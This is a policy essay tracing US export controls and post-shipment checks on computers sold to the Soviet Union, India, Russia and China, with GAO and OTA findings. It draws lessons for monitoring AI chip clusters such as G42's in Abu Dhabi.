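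According to OTA, the Soviets also altered equipment at the plant to make military vehicles. Even a careful reader of the printouts might have missed this, since production planning probably looks much the same for army trucks as for civilian ones. The computer could have helped the Soviet army while staying in the approved room and doing the licensed kind of work.

Commerce learned about most violations in other ways. A draft study in the CIA file found that over half of its cases began with information from the trade, and that most diversions happened in Western Europe after a licensed export. These diversions resemble the recent chip-smuggling cases, in which the weak point was a company between the manufacturer and the final user. Commerce was also slow to learn what had left the country. *The Monitoring of Technology Transfer to the USSR* (Basiuk, 1982) found that exporters reported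 their actual shipments only when a licence expired, up to two years after it was issued.

### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union was already developing its own computers, the Ryad series, with five East European allies. The first machines appeared in late 1972. OTA calls them functional duplicates of an IBM family from the 1960s, and they could run IBM's operating software with minor changes. CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* put the project at least three years behind schedule.

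The Soviet lag grew over this period. OTA compares a Soviet machine from 1955 with an American one from 1954, but puts the Ryad computers six to eight years behind. Export controls may have contributed, though OTA gives more weight to problems in the Soviet economy, such as the lack of contact between designers and users.

Visits to Dubna could not have stopped this copying, because the Soviet Union learned from published literature and its East German partners had access to IBM technology. The Soviet Union bought relatively few Western computers between 1972 and 1977, worth about $150 million, including $44 million worth from the United States.

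Engineers whom the seller stations at a site for years to supervise the buyer's staff will probably also teach them something. OTA cites a 1976 report in which a Pentagon advisory panel ranked training and prolonged contact between buyer and seller among the most effective ways to transfer technology. A deal that relies on resident staff should therefore separate the people who monitor the machines from those who help the customer use them.

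The Soviet Union still wanted American computers after it began building its own. By the early 1980s Dubna was running its CDC-6500 alongside Soviet-made machines, including two from the Ryad series, according to a Russian-language history by JINR. In 1990 the US Commerce Department let Control Data sell the Soviet Union six mainframes worth $32 million for studying the safety of civilian nuclear reactors. The company said they were the most powerful computers the West had sent there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990).

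### A Cray for India's weather forecasters

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but the same machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the US and Indian governments tentatively agreed on safeguards for a $15 million machine, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. It would be the first sale of such a computer to a non-Western country.

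India's weather centre, NCMRWF, received a single-processor Cray X-MP/14 and inaugurated it on March 25, 1989, more than two years after the tentative agreement. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) describes it as a machine of limited power, sold under strict conditions. The United States barred its use for space and nuclear research and kept it under direct American security until 1994.

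The restrictions seem to have had some effect. When critics later asked whether India could misuse the machine, Cray officials pointed to complaints in the Indian press that "American highhandedness" had kept aeronautical engineers away from it (*Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery*, 2021). This is good evidence that the guards turned away people who asked openly for access, but much weaker evidence that an approved meteorologist could not have run a calculation for a friend in the missile programme.

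India also worked on alternatives. In 1988 it set up a state computing centre, C-DAC, with 300 million rupees for three years, and by 1990 it had a prototype of its PARAM supercomputer, according to SPRAT's *PARAM*, a short web summary. The summary attributes the programme to American refusals to sell Crays. The long negotiations may well have encouraged it, but the supervision in Delhi can't have caused it, because C-DAC was founded before the X-MP went into service.

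By 1994 the government had ordered a backup computer for the Cray from the National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reports that the backup would cost 5 million rupees, compared with 200 million for the Cray. The head of the team that built it said the two machines had the same computing power, but the weather forecasters were not yet convinced.

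The restrictions probably encouraged India to develop its own computers, but India did not abandon American suppliers. Washington relaxed the restrictions in the 1990s, and by 2018 the same weather centre was running a Cray XC40, according to *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers* (Feldman, 2018).

### Unlicensed computers in Russia and China

In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the performance level above which computers needed an export licence. It relied on a Stanford University study that concluded the spread of high-performance computers could no longer be controlled. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this conclusion and did not assess how countries of concern could use the machines for military purposes.

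Exporters then sent several computers to Russia and China without licenses, and GAO counted 17 that were exported illegally. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 1998), GAO's testimony to the Senate, reports that some illegal shipments went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. IBM's subsidiary for the region pleaded guilty in 1998 to selling 17 computers to the laboratory, Arzamas-16, and paid an $8.5 million fine. Russia's atomic energy minister had drawn attention to the laboratories' American computers by discussing them publicly in early 1997.

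Another machine, made by Sun Microsystems, turned up at a military research institute in Changsha, China, in 1997. China let the United States take it back. This is an exception to OTA's 1979 view that a threat to reclaim a computer had "almost no credibility", although returning one machine is much easier than returning a data centre.

Congress responded with a law that required exporters to notify Commerce before selling faster computers to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Commerce also had to check each of these computers after shipment. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), exporters proposed 938 sales to supposedly civilian users in the period it examined, and most went ahead without a licence.

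The law applied to computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS, or 2 billion theoretical operations per second. *Concerns Over High Performance*, a review of computer exports to China, cites a Defense Department warning that a buyer could report a modest system and later add processors, each below the limit, without telling anyone. AI clusters also grow in small units, so a threshold should apply to the total computing power at a site, not to each delivery.

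### Inspections compared with machines

GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in fiscal year 1998 exporters shipped 390 computers that needed a check, and Commerce had checked 104 of them, or 27%. Nearly two-thirds of the 286 unchecked computers had gone to China.

| Exports | Machines | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers sold to Communist countries, late 1970s | At least 107 agreements | Visits by the seller; Commerce did not know how many reports were missing | The reviewing officer had found nothing wrong |
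| All strategic goods, April 1977 to January 1978 | No count | 5 by American officials | Doubts in 4 cases |
| Cray for India | 1 | Direct American security until 1994 | Guards refused unapproved users |
| Computers in China before the 1998 law took effect | American machines dominated the market | 1 by American officials | No published result |
| Computers that needed a check, fiscal year 1998 | 390 | 104 completed | All favourable, but an unfinished check found 2 possible diversions |

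Commerce was able to report that all 104 completed checks were favourable because the one that had found a problem was still open. That check involved two computers that had possibly gone to a military user. Anyone reading a summary from G42's monitoring system should therefore ask about open cases too.

Even if all 104 visits had found no misuse, they would have been weak evidence about the other 286 machines. If buyers had misused nine of the 390, a random sample of 104 would have missed all nine about 6% of the time. The actual sample was not random, because China allowed no visits until June 1998, when it agreed to some under a memorandum with Washington, and many exports did not meet the memorandum's requirements. Inspectors could have visited every machine in India and Israel and still missed any misuse in China.

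The single check in China before then provides almost no information. If a fifth of the American computers there had been used for military work, one random visit would have missed this four times out of five.

A favourable result from a visit meant only that someone had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the licence or exemption. GAO said in May 2000 testimony, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, that such visits help detect physical diversion but, "as traditionally conducted", do not verify what the computer is used for.

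China's own high-performance computer industry grew despite the supervision. In the late 1990s, the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* found that China had no real industry of this kind. In 2010 a supercomputer designed in Changsha became the world's fastest, using Intel and Nvidia chips, and in 2016 a machine with Chinese processors took first place. The earlier imports may have helped China train programmers, but China had too many other sources of knowledge for anyone to say how much.

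### What carries over to an AI cluster

A cluster in Abu Dhabi is easier to inspect than the scattered machines of the 1990s because inspectors know which building to visit. American officials used similar reasoning when Israeli universities wanted a Cray and several smaller computers. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, the Energy Department came to support the Cray but opposed the smaller machines because a scientist working on a bomb would be less likely to be caught using an in-house computer.

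Another official opposed the Cray because many people would use it over a network, saying that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access". A Gulf cluster has this problem on a much larger scale, since guards can't turn away a remote tenant as they turned away engineers in Delhi. The weather centre also had one main job, so a missile calculation should have been easier to spot there than among a cloud company's many customers.

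The Indian case suggests that supervising AI chips for about five years might be enough, because by then a thief would gain much less from them. When American security for the X-MP ended in 1994, the machine had been running for about that long and its design was out of date. This reasoning does not extend to model weights, which need protection from the first day.

Inspection rights have to be in place before delivery. Even after the 1998 memorandum, Commerce did not visit computers that had reached China earlier, and thought asking would be futile. The host state must also agree to let inspectors in. BIS modelled its data-centre approvals on an older programme under which Chinese companies accepted on-site reviews. GAO later found that Commerce had no agreement with the Chinese government on conducting those reviews, eWeek reported. G42's consent to inspections would also not be enough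 without the UAE government's.

Buyers now have more bargaining power than India had. India wanted one or two computers and accepted foreign guards to get one, whereas G42 is a much bigger customer and is backed by an American military partner. Washington may also loosen its terms even without foreign competition. It relaxed its controls in 1996, although GAO found two years later that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in the countries of concern.

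Checking also requires staff and deadlines. According to the Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG 2026), BIS analysts still select high-risk shipments and ask export control officers to visit the users. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it can't show how common misuse is among the shipments that weren't selected. Random checks would help estimate that. In the 1970s, a seller could fall more than a year behind on its reports before anyone in Washington asked for them, so late reports should trigger any automatic suspension of deliveries, as missing chips would.
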